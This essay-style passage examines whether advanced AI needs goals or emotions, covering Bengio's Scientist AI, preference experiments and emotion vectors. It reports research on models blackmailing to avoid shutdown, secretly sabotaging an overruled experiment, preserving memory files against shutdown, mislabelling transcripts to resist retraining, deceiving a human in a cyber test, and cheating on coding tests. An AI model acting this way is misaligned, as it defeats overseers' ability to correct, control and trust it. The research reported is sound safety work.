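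Bengio and colleagues think dangerous predictors are rare because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To do severe harm to 100 users, it might have to approve 100 bad replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 10^−20,000. They say this number is only illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence is the weak point, since a single error, such as treating flattery as always harmless, could lead to all 10,000 bad approvals. They reply that nothing in training favours mistakes that happen to serve a harmful end. This is fairly convincing for an elaborate deception, but less so for a simple misconception, because models often learn simple patterns first.

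### Who chooses the questions?

*Superintelligence 15* quotes an old objection by Yudkowsky to the idea of an oracle without goals. An AI needs goals because it must decide what to learn and which lines of thought to follow. A person who is asked the time and says "7:30" may not notice wanting anything, but she had to buy a watch, look at it, and want to answer.

Yudkowsky is right that good answers require a directed search. But such a search can aim only to solve a calculation, such as finding a shorter proof or the best move in chess. The risk would arise if the search extended to getting more hardware or better information from outside, which was Bostrom's worry about tools.

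A useful scientific system would also have to choose experiments, and the Scientist AI's designers say that predictions are enough for this. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and both predict a 70% chance of a positive result in experiment A. Running A would not help determine which theory is right. In experiment B, one theory predicts a 90% chance of a positive result and the other predicts 10%, so a positive result would raise the probability of the first theory from 50% to 90%. A few lines of ordinary code could compare the two experiments and pick B, so the predictor would not need goals of its own.

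But the code now has the goal of learning as much as possible. The most informative experiment on a new virus might be to release it in a city, so the scaffold would have to check both experiments and answers for harm. Bengio and colleagues add that if a trained component chooses which databases or programs to use, developers should reward that component for improving the predictor's fit to its data, not for the component's effects on the world. They leave the design of a full agent for later work.

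This is a good answer when someone can list the possible experiments. But in difficult research, thinking of the right question is often most of the work. Code that people can easily read may not be able to find that question, and might have to use the predictor to guess what a brilliant scientist would investigate next. The prediction would then reflect that imaginary scientist's goals.

### When someone acts on the answer

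People consult an oracle to act on its answers. Genewein and colleagues therefore count a question-answering machine that interacts with a lasting world as an agent whose only actions are pieces of text. If its aim is to minimise its future prediction errors, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable or to lead users towards questions with predictable answers. The rules for the disinterested predictor are meant to remove this incentive by ensuring that its training never depends on what happens after it answers.

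Publishing a prediction can change whether it is true. Suppose an oracle announces a 90% chance that a bank will fail, and frightened customers withdraw their money, so the chance really becomes 90%. If it had announced 5%, they would have stayed calm and the chance would have been 5%. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the other. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes that an oracle should answer with a set of values in such cases instead of picking one. The disinterested predictor leaves the choice to the scaffold, which might follow a published rule to prefer the less harmful forecast. That seems sensible for a bank, but whoever writes the rule is then deciding what will happen.

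A program can also turn a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carrying out each answer and reporting back the result. Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn that a user could do this deliberately or by accident. They also accept that asking for plans could bring back the dangers of instrumental goals. If the best way to finish a project involves avoiding shutdown, an accurate prediction of a capable agent's plan will include that step, whether or not the predictor itself has the goal of finishing the project.

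The predictor may thus have no goals even though the system that contains it does, and people would be affected by the whole system's behaviour. This arrangement still has an advantage over an agent like the one in CoinRun, because an inspector can find and delete a goal that somebody wrote into a program.

### Can a separate guard supply the judgment?

Bengio's group also wants to use the Scientist AI as a guard for other companies' agents. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that filters alone cannot make an AI safe. They prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful requests from innocent ones. They prove a similar result for some harmful answers, which can get past even a filter with more computing power than the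 model. They conclude that an AI's judgment about harm has to be part of its intelligence.

Bengio and colleagues had already said that a guard must be at least as capable as the AI it watches. Ball and colleagues reply that, if so, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted AI. One reason to use it is that the two would do different jobs. A guard that only makes predictions could estimate whether a surgical robot's next cut was safe without being able to perform the surgery itself. But running two very capable systems would be expensive, and the guard could still miss unsafe actions.

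The proof shows that such models can exist, not that ordinary models hide harm this well, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models they construct may be contrived. It also concerns filters that cannot see inside the model. More importantly, recognising harm is different from having goals, and the Scientist AI is supposed to do only the first. The result is a good reason not to rely on an outside filter alone, but it does not show that intelligence requires goals.

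Ball and colleagues also argue that some situations require agency, because carrying out an action may be the only way to learn how harmful it is. This is a reason to run experiments, but people or a scaffold could run them. If an action might kill everyone, testing it is no better an option for an agent than for an oracle.

### The cost of keeping people involved

Even if a system without goals is possible, companies may prefer to sell agents. Genewein and colleagues accept that superhuman performance may not require agency, but they expect the most influential systems to be fully autonomous agents because human supervision is slow and expensive. The delay depends on how often the AI has to wait for people. *Superintelligence 15* notes that a daily check-in would hardly slow down an AI that did an enormous amount of work in between, but having people understand and approve every internal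 decision would slow it down a great deal.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that a scaffold can search the web, query databases and run programs, so the complete system need not be passive. It might then compete with ordinary agents on many tasks. Their rules would still forbid training the predictor on the results of its own actions, which is how developers improve many agents. If that method keeps its advantage, a company that follows the rules will have a weaker product.

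As a compromise, Genewein and colleagues mention "myopic" AI, which aims only at short-term rewards and so has less reason to gather resources for later. A company could also keep the scaffold and gradually relax it. Raising the harm threshold from 1 to 3 might take one line of code, and the scaffold would then release the answer that made a disaster ten times as likely. The 2025 paper concedes that technical measures are not enough and also calls for laws and international treaties.

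This objection is about what people will choose to build, so it can't show that a superintelligence needs goals. It does affect how much good the proposal would do, because one company's harmless predictor would not protect anyone from another company's agent unless the second company agreed to use that predictor as a guard.

### Harm without a hostile machine

A system with no goals would still be dangerous in the wrong hands. Bengio and colleagues warn that people could use a Scientist AI to design biological weapons or write propaganda tailored to particular voters. The 2026 safety theorem explicitly excludes such misuse. It also excludes errors caused by too little data or computing power. In the drug example, the system gave the drug about an 80% chance of working after data from three patients. That was correct given its two theories, but a hospital that treated the figure as settled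 could harm many people.

Bostrom noted that an oracle that works as intended might give one person or group enormous power. The science writer Clay Farris Naff, commenting on *Superintelligence 15*, thought this was a reason to give a superintelligence some autonomy, so that it could refuse an order to commit genocide. A scaffold could also refuse, by withholding the answer. But the scaffold's owner could rewrite it, and a predictor with no goals would have no reason to resist.

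## What do experiments show about motivations in current AI systems?

Today's language models make fairly consistent choices when researchers ask which of two outcomes they prefer, but those preferences often make no difference to how well they perform tasks. In simulated workplaces, some models have disobeyed instructions in order to protect something nobody had told them to protect. This is the best evidence so far that models have motivations beyond their instructions, although it comes from situations researchers designed to bring out such behaviour.

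### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent prefers. It can describe a set of preferences only if they don't form a cycle. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, but water to tea, has no utility function for drinks.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) looked for utility functions in 23 language models, using 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

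Because models sometimes answer the same question differently, the researchers gave each outcome a range of possible utilities, in the shape of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The predicted probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a parrot has a mean utility of 1 and a kettle has a mean of 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. If both variances were 2, it would give Φ(0.5), or about 69%. A computer finds the means and variances that best match the model's recorded choices, and the researchers then check how often the fitted utilities predict its preferences.

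The predictions were more accurate for larger models. If a model chose at random, its preferences would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but for the largest models the figure was below 1%. Simple classifiers could also estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

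Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also tended to dislike futures in which their strongest preferences had changed. The models were only ranking descriptions of possible futures, so this doesn't show that they actively resist such changes, as Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge.

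### Different wording, different preferences

A model may rank options consistently when asked one way but rank them differently when asked another way. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found that GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's preferences between earlier and later rewards changed so much with the method of asking that their direct answers could be misleading. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models favoured equal splits in simple games about dividing money, but that hiding the social context shifted them towards maximising payoffs. A 2025 study by Mikaelson and colleagues, cited in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that most models lacked unified preferences about trade-offs involving AI itself.

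*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that if people could legitimately read two wordings differently, a model's different answers to them are not evidence of failure. For example, sharing money with a person is arguably a different choice from dividing points on a screen.

Some odd patterns are also very stable. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 would save younger or older people. Without a hint from the user, it chose the young 57% of the time. When the user expressed a preference for saving the young, this rose to between 79% and 94%, depending on the wording. When the user preferred saving the old, the model still chose the young more often than it did without a hint, between 63% and 78% of the time. The same pattern appeared in all ten rewordings of the user's remark. The model reacted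 reliably to the remark, but it neither followed the user nor stuck to a fixed preference.

Researchers can average over several wordings, as Mazeika and colleagues did, but the average can be stable even when a model's answers change with the wording. If a model chooses the parrot 90% of the time under one wording and 30% under another, the average will be 60% each time researchers repeat the test, although the model doesn't choose the parrot at that rate under either wording.

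### Preferences that don't motivate

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for something they want, as people usually do. The utilities they fitted for seven models correctly predicted 94% of further choices on average. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would bring about either an outcome the model ranked high or one it ranked low. Three AI judges compared the entries without knowing what the sponsor had offered.

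| Version A | Version B | Comparisons won by A |
|---|---|---|
| Urged to make an effort | Not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Offered a high-ranked outcome | Offered a low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Offered a harmful outcome | Offered no outcome | 40.5% |

Offering models an outcome they preferred made no reliable difference to their work, even when the outcome was saving a thousand lives. The models could have done better, since urging them to try improved their work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but the offers of harmful outcomes were no more believable and did make their work worse. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so a learned aversion may affect a model's work even if a ranked preference doesn't. They did not test the most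 advanced models.

Models' preferences predict some of their other behaviour. Slama and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, had five frontier models rank 72 entities and then advise users on which entities to donate to. The advice closely matched the rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, and the models refused more often when a question involved an entity they ranked low. But on a reading test in which correct answers would earn money for one of the entities, two models did slightly better for their favourites, one did slightly worse and two showed no clear effect. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that required the models to act on their own.

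These results fit together if a preference carries over mainly to other choices between the same things. Advising someone to donate to a charity is very similar to stating a preference for it, whereas writing a better essay to benefit the charity is not. But a preference can fail to carry over even to another choice if the two choices are too different. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), preferences fitted to models' answers mispredicted the results of games the same models played, most consistently how much money they won for themselves.

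Choice experiments can therefore detect a goal in the sense of a pattern in what a model chooses, and the classifiers add some evidence that an internal state represents this pattern, but neither method can detect a felt desire. Zhou and Ackerman's results are also a good reason not to assume that this internal state drives everything the model does.

### How hard does a model try?

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not be using it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by measuring how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given. Their score is

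goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result)

so a model that acts at random scores 0 and one that uses all its relevant abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are poor.

In one of their tasks, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement was slightly wrong, so it needed several for a good estimate. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose the model would average 17 cm if it measured as carefully as it could, but it actually averages 16 cm. Its score would be (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

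Nobody can directly observe the result a model would get by using its full ability, so Everitt and colleagues estimated it. They had the model only measure a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated what would happen if it made errors of that size and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random interruptions. For these, they similarly estimated how well it could plan and how well it could carry out a plan.

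Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, though the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came close. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not eliminate the shortfall.

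The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score measures something general. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than other models when it also had to work out the arrangement. However, all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and the researchers had to leave out models that reason at length before answering, because those models often made up the results of their actions.

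These scores are now out of date, but the newer models Zhou and Ackerman tested also did better work when someone urged them to, which suggests that the problem had not gone away by 2026. In the maze experiments by Arghal and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B chose the best move less often in larger and more cluttered mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. Its failures therefore seem to depend on how hard the task is.

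A goal-directedness score measures only behaviour that serves an instruction. Everitt and colleagues state that they did not measure goals a model might have acquired in training, such as keeping its answers short. Such a goal could lower the score. For example, a model that seemed to put little effort into measuring blocks might have been trying to finish quickly.

### Simulated workplaces

Researchers have put models in fictional jobs to look for goals that conflict with instructions. In 2025, Anthropic researchers and others gave models control of simulated company systems to study what they called *agentic misalignment*. They found that some models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Other scenarios involved corporate espionage and murder. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing blackmail in the original tests.

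In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in July 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues looked for new failures in 14 more recent models. In one scenario, a model worked on a research project that would change another AI and might stop that AI from withdrawing consent to experiments. The model had already objected on record, and the project leader had overruled it.

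Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and let the team believe it had gone to plan. It interfered openly in another eight. Of the other 11 models in this test, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and only once. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team. In a separate shutdown scenario, Gemini was told to comply gracefully, but in one run it tried to preserve its memory files, first openly and then secretly.

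In another scenario, a company founder asked the model to help hide a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered company records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 did so in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Altering the records is serious misconduct, but it's weak evidence that the models had motivations of their own, because the founder had asked for help. In some other runs, GPT-5.5 went against the founder's wishes and warned the investors, which is better evidence of such motivations.

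These rates do not show how often models would misbehave in ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted them while testing particular models. A model with a low rate might misbehave more often in a different version of the scenario.

A model can also have a low rate of harmful actions because it often fails to reach a decision. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave one older open model, Qwen2.5-32B, 94 conflicts in which it could keep its assigned goal only by doing something harmful. When they stated the facts and the harmful option, the model took that option in 45.3% of runs. The rate fell to 25.4% when the model had to work out the option for itself, and to 2.8% when it also had to find the facts in a simulated mailbox. But the model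 never reached a decision either way in 84% of the mailbox runs, and roughly one in six of the remaining runs ended in harm. The 2.8% is therefore not very reassuring, because a more capable model might find the facts more often.

### When the consequences change

Lynch and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment that gives a better idea of what the models were trying to achieve. They showed models transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help run a mass surveillance system, and asked them to judge whether Claude had complied with its operator. The correct label was always "non-compliant".

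In one version, the researchers said that developers would train future models against the behaviour in transcripts labelled non-compliant. In the other, they said developers would do this with transcripts labelled compliant. The transcripts and the correct answer were the same in both. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time when the correct label would discourage refusals, but 3.3% of the time when the wrong label would do so. For Claude Mythos Preview, the figures were 85.6% and 16.7%.

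Judges from other companies made far fewer errors when the correct label would discourage refusals. GPT-5.5 was wrong 11.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1%. But the researchers chose transcripts about things that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so these results don't show that other companies' models are more honest in general.

The researchers changed which label would protect refusals and checked whether the answers changed, so the experiment can detect a goal in the sense of steering towards an outcome. It also shows that the stated consequence helped cause the wrong labels, but not which internal state was responsible. The sabotage scenario is weaker evidence of a goal, because a model that interferes with an experiment could be protecting the other AI, acting out a role or misjudging its authority. Neither test can show that a model feels strongly about anything.

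### Role-play, ambiguity, pressure or a learned goal

Language models are trained on many stories in which a threatened machine fights back, and they may be continuing such a story when an experiment puts them in the machine's position. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* notes that models can adopt personas with radically different preferences, and identifies an internal pattern in two models that tracks these preferences as they shift. A model playing a role may therefore also have real internal preferences that come with the role. Unlike a more deeply learned goal, though, these preferences should disappear when the role changes.

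Models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the sabotage scenario might be a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those runs and in four of the other eight, so its stated suspicions explain little. In Anthropic's original blackmail scenario, suppressing the internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a test raised its rate of blackmail from zero to about 7%. Recognising a test seems to have improved that model's behaviour, at least.

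Ambiguous instructions explain more of the wrong labels. Some judges in the labelling experiment argued that a model that refused a harmful request had complied with its developer's rules, even if it had disobeyed the operator. When the researchers defined compliance more strictly, Claude Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, and it often declined to give a label. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the instructions were equally ambiguous when the researchers reversed the consequences. Even with an explicit option to decline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong label 26.7% of the time if the correct one would discourage refusals. With the consequences reversed, no Claude judge gave the wrong label more than 3.3% of the time.

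Pressure to finish a task is a better explanation for other cases. In Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment, Qwen chose harm in 47.8% of responses when it could describe its next action in a sentence, but in 73.8% when it had to choose from a list of software tools in the same situation. In a separate test, they could partly predict Qwen's choices from how important it rated the goal and how severe it rated the harm, so it was not pursuing its goal without regard to harm.

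Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes a more alarming case from the UK's AI Security Institute. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's unreleased Mythos 5 created fake identities, tried to trick a person into approving malicious code, and later disguised what it had done. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, since nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. Its only final goal may have been to complete the test. But the goal of completing a task can't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged an experiment it was supposed to run.

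A learned goal is the most natural explanation for the wrong labels that remained under clear instructions. Developers train Claude to refuse certain harmful requests, and the judges acted as though they also had the goal of making future models refuse them. The two goals are different but may rarely have conflicted in training, much as "get the coin" and "go right" did not conflict for the CoinRun agent. If so, training a model to behave well could accidentally train it to stop developers from changing that behaviour.

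## What difference would emotions make?

Emotions could greatly change what a superintelligence does, if "emotion" means an internal state that shifts its priorities. Whether it feels anything would matter a great deal for how people ought to treat it, but would be much less useful for predicting its behaviour.

Calling a machine emotional may mean that it recognises emotion in others, displays emotion, has functional emotions, or feels emotion. A *functional emotion* is an internal state that affects a system's thinking and behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not the system feels anything. Even people can have one of these without another. A con artist can recognise loneliness without sharing it, and an actor can display grief on cue. A poker player with a terrible hand may be frightened and bet differently because of it, without showing the fear.

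Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence includes social skills, so a system that met it would have to recognise emotions well and probably display them convincingly. A call-centre program that detects anger in a caller's voice and apologises already does a little of both. These abilities don't help much in predicting what a system would do when it isn't dealing with people, but a functional emotion might.

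### Why a busy agent might need emotions

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that computer programs did not think as people do, partly because human thinking is closely tied to emotion and serves many motives at once. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, tried to show how a theory that treats thinking as information processing could account for emotion and multiple motives. He was explaining human behaviour rather than predicting what computers would do.

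Simon starts from a mind that can attend to only a few things at a time. It can still have many goals if it puts them in a queue and has rules for when to move on. It might move on because it has achieved a goal, because the result is good enough, because time has run out ("impatience"), or because it has tried every method it knows ("discouragement"). None of this requires emotion. But a queue alone can't deal with emergencies, such as a car appearing while someone is crossing a road. The mind also needs a process that keeps watch in the background and can interrupt everything else.

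Simon identifies much of what people call emotion with this interruption. A loud noise, a worrying memory or a bodily need can set it off. Thirst, for example, grows by the hour until it passes a threshold and interrupts the pursuit of other goals. Interruptions are mostly useful, as when a trained soldier hears aircraft and takes cover, but a stimulus that keeps interrupting can also disrupt the response to it. Simon assumed that the feeling of emotion comes from the body's arousal, and largely left that feeling out of his theory.

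Sloman and Croucher (1981) applied similar reasoning to machines in *Why robots will have emotions*. They argued that emotions arise when motives interact, because something that fulfils or violates one motive can disturb the processes that other motives have started. Sloman (1990) agreed with a suggestion that emotions may emerge from the behaviour a system needs to survive in the real world. If so, a robot with a deadline, a low battery and a person in its way might have something like anxiety without anyone programming it to be anxious.

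The physicist Claudius Gros took the argument furthest. In *Emotional control* (2011), he points out that an independent agent must keep choosing goals with limited information, time and computing power. Human brains think with fast electrical signals. Slower chemical signals, such as dopamine and serotonin, change how whole brain regions work, for instance by switching an animal from concentrating to exploring. Gros calls this slower system "emotional control". It also helps to select goals. For example, a father playing chess with his young daughter may try to lose without making it obvious, because affection has changed what he wants from the game.

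In principle, an agent could instead calculate at every moment what would best serve a single lifelong goal. Gros doubts that any intelligence, however powerful its hardware, could do this in time, because predicting the world is too hard. He concludes that advanced AI will probably have real synthetic emotions. Since animals with greater mental abilities also seem to have richer emotions, he finds it "amusing to speculate" that superhuman intelligences might be hyper-emotional.

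These arguments give good reason to think that a busy agent needs some quick way to set priorities, but that mechanism might not look much like human emotion. A computer's operating system interrupts one program to run another, and few people would call it emotional. Simon's theory also gives a reason to doubt that greater intelligence means more emotion. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, but with practice the interruptions become rarer, and so do the signs of emotion. A superintelligence that was seldom surprised might be very calm. But it might also take on problems as hard for it as cycling is for a beginner, and then Gros could be right.

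### One threat variable

Suppose a delivery robot in a factory has a number T, between 0 and 1, that represents how threatening its surroundings are. A loud bang raises T to 0.8, and T then halves every minute. The robot's designers have made three of its settings depend on T.

| Setting | Formula | Calm (T = 0.1) | Alarmed (T = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of processing spent watching its surroundings | 0.2 + 0.6T | 26% | 68% |
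| Highest collision risk it accepts | 5% × (1 − T) | 4.5% | 1% |
| How far ahead it plans | 60 − 50T seconds | 55 seconds | 20 seconds |

The robot's goal is to deliver a parcel, whatever the value of T. Its route includes a short cut with a 2% risk of collision and a charger where a brief stop brings a benefit 40 seconds later. When the robot is calm, it takes the short cut and stops at the charger. When it is alarmed, it avoids the short cut because the risk is too high, and skips the charger because the benefit is too far off.

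If the robot refuses the short cut, an observer who knows the formulas but cannot see T can infer that 5% × (1 − T) is below 2%, so T is above 0.6. The robot is therefore planning less than 30 seconds ahead and will pass the charger. It is also spending more than 56% of its processing on its surroundings, so it should be quick to notice a person stepping into its path. If the designers had set caution, planning and attention separately, the observer could not infer from the refusal whether the robot would pass the charger.

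The observer can also predict how long the alarm will last. The robot will start using the short cut again about 25 seconds after the bang, when T falls to 0.6, but it won't stop at the charger until T reaches 0.4, a minute after the bang. Someone who banged a saucepan every 30 seconds could keep the robot away from the charger until its battery ran out. This resembles Simon's alarm that goes off too often to be useful, and suggests that a functional emotion can be a weakness that other people can exploit.

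### Emotion vectors in a language model

Researchers at Anthropic have found internal states in a language model that play a somewhat similar role. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. Each story was about a character feeling that emotion, but couldn't use the word or its direct synonyms. They recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, as it processed the stories.

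To get the *emotion vector* for fear, the researchers averaged the activity over the fear stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. For example, if the activity were just two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for fear and (3, 2) overall, the fear vector would be (2, 0). They also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text.

The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg.

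To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the model's internal activity or subtracted them from it, which they call *steering*. They had the model choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. By the usual chess formula, if two activities were equally rated before steering, the model would choose the steered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

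Steering also changed how often the model misbehaved. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the model learns from company emails that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. In a programming task, it has to sum lists of numbers faster than any legitimate method allows, but it can pass the tests with a trick that gives wrong answers on other lists. The researchers steered the model by the same modest amount in both cases.

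| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the programming task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" or towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

The blackmail tests used an early version of the model, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so readily that it didn't blackmail anyone. The vectors also seem to matter without steering, since across six versions of the scenario, the model blackmailed more often in those where its "desperate" vector was naturally more active.

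A monitor that looked for emotional language would have missed some of these effects. In one example, the model cheated after the researchers steered it towards desperation, but nothing it wrote sounded desperate. Steering it away from calm was easier to spot, because the model wrote things like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

Whether an emotion was pleasant or unpleasant was also a poor guide to how the model would behave. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. A little extra anger increased it, but a lot reduced it, because the model told the whole company about the affair and could no longer threaten to reveal it. Making the model less nervous also increased blackmail, apparently with fewer moral doubts.

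These results are strong evidence of functional emotions, but they don't support Gros's claim that advanced intelligence needs them. Claude probably has them because it learned to predict human writing, in which desperate people act differently from calm ones. The vectors were active in much the same way before Anthropic trained the model to be an assistant. A superintelligence that had learned mainly from something other than human writing might have no such states, or might have states that no human word describes.

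The vectors also differ from the slow moods that Gros had in mind. They track whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is about to produce, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state belonging to the assistant. The model can reactivate the same emotion by attending to earlier text, so it might still seem from outside to stay in one mood.

These results don't show that Claude feels desperate. The same vectors also activate for a user's fear or a fictional character's, and representing a widower's grief accurately is not the same as grieving. Steering shows that a representation affects what the model does, but it could have that effect whether or not the model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues leave open whether Claude has feelings.

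### Full-spectrum superintelligence

The philosopher David Pearce thinks feeling should be part of the definition of superintelligence. His "full-spectrum superintelligence" would have to master conscious experience as well as mathematics and engineering. In his view, something that had never felt pain would not know one of the most important facts about the world, however skilled it was at other tasks.

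Pearce also expects this kind of understanding to make a mind compassionate. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own body when they see someone touch another person, which gives them a strong reason not to hurt anyone. In Pearce's view, a full-spectrum superintelligence would understand the suffering of all creatures from each creature's own perspective. He doubts digital computers could ever do this, because he thinks they cannot combine separate pieces of experience into a single mind. He expects superintelligence to come from people who redesign their own biology.

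One objection is that changing the definition doesn't remove any danger. A digital system that could outwit everyone but had no feelings would not be a full-spectrum superintelligence, but people would still have to worry about it. *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (VanRullen, 2025) treats intelligence and consciousness as separate dimensions, so a system could in theory have a great deal of one and none of the other. Pearce would need to show that a system without experience must also lack abilities that matter for gaining power, such as planning or persuasion. Persuasion is his best candidate, but a system without experience might still learn what frightens people by studying what they say and do.

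It is also doubtful that understanding suffering leads to kindness, since a torturer may understand it very well. Sharing the victim's pain would be a better deterrent, but a mind that shared everyone's pain would mainly have a reason to make it stop, which it could do in terrible ways. In *Detecting Qualia in Natural and Artificial Agents* (2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy warns that a conscious superintelligence might decide to rid the world of suffering by killing all living things, destroying all other AIs and finally destroying itself. Pearce also gives priority to ending suffering, but he wants to change biology so that life is pleasant. His definition doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence would prefer this method.

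### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has suggested that developers give AI "maternal instincts", so that it would care about people even when it was more powerful than they were. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that people will not be able to keep AI submissive once it is much more intelligent than they are. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He admitted that he did not know how to build such instincts into AI.

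The proposal doesn't depend on whether the AI feels anything. The AI would need a final goal of looking after people, and perhaps a functional emotion that made their distress urgent, as a baby's crying wakes its mother. If developers could instil such a goal, the AI would have a reason to keep it, because it would expect people to be worse off if it stopped caring. Häggström's paperclip maximiser has the same kind of reason to keep its own goal, and Hinton made much the same point about mothers.

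Instilling the goal is the hard part. In *Genes, affect, and reason*, Moss (2016) notes the common view that robots need something like emotion to narrow down their options, but argues that human-like emotion is hard to add because it belongs to an evolved biological system. Training could also produce an imitation of care. An AI rewarded for making people feel looked after might learn to please them rather than care about them, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right.

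In one example from the Anthropic study, a user was afraid that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, Claude politely explained how coincidences can mislead people and suggested a test. When the researchers steered it towards "loving", it called the paintings a gift and recommended painting sunrises. When they steered it away from "loving", it rejected the idea more bluntly. In a wider set of tests, steering towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made the model more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear, and steering away from them made it harsher.

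This result suggests that warmth is a poor measure of care, since a good mother would have told the painter the truth, and that developers who selected the warmest model might get one that flatters people. It isn't a direct test of Hinton's proposal, because adding a pattern associated with love in human writing is very different from giving a system the goal of caring for people.

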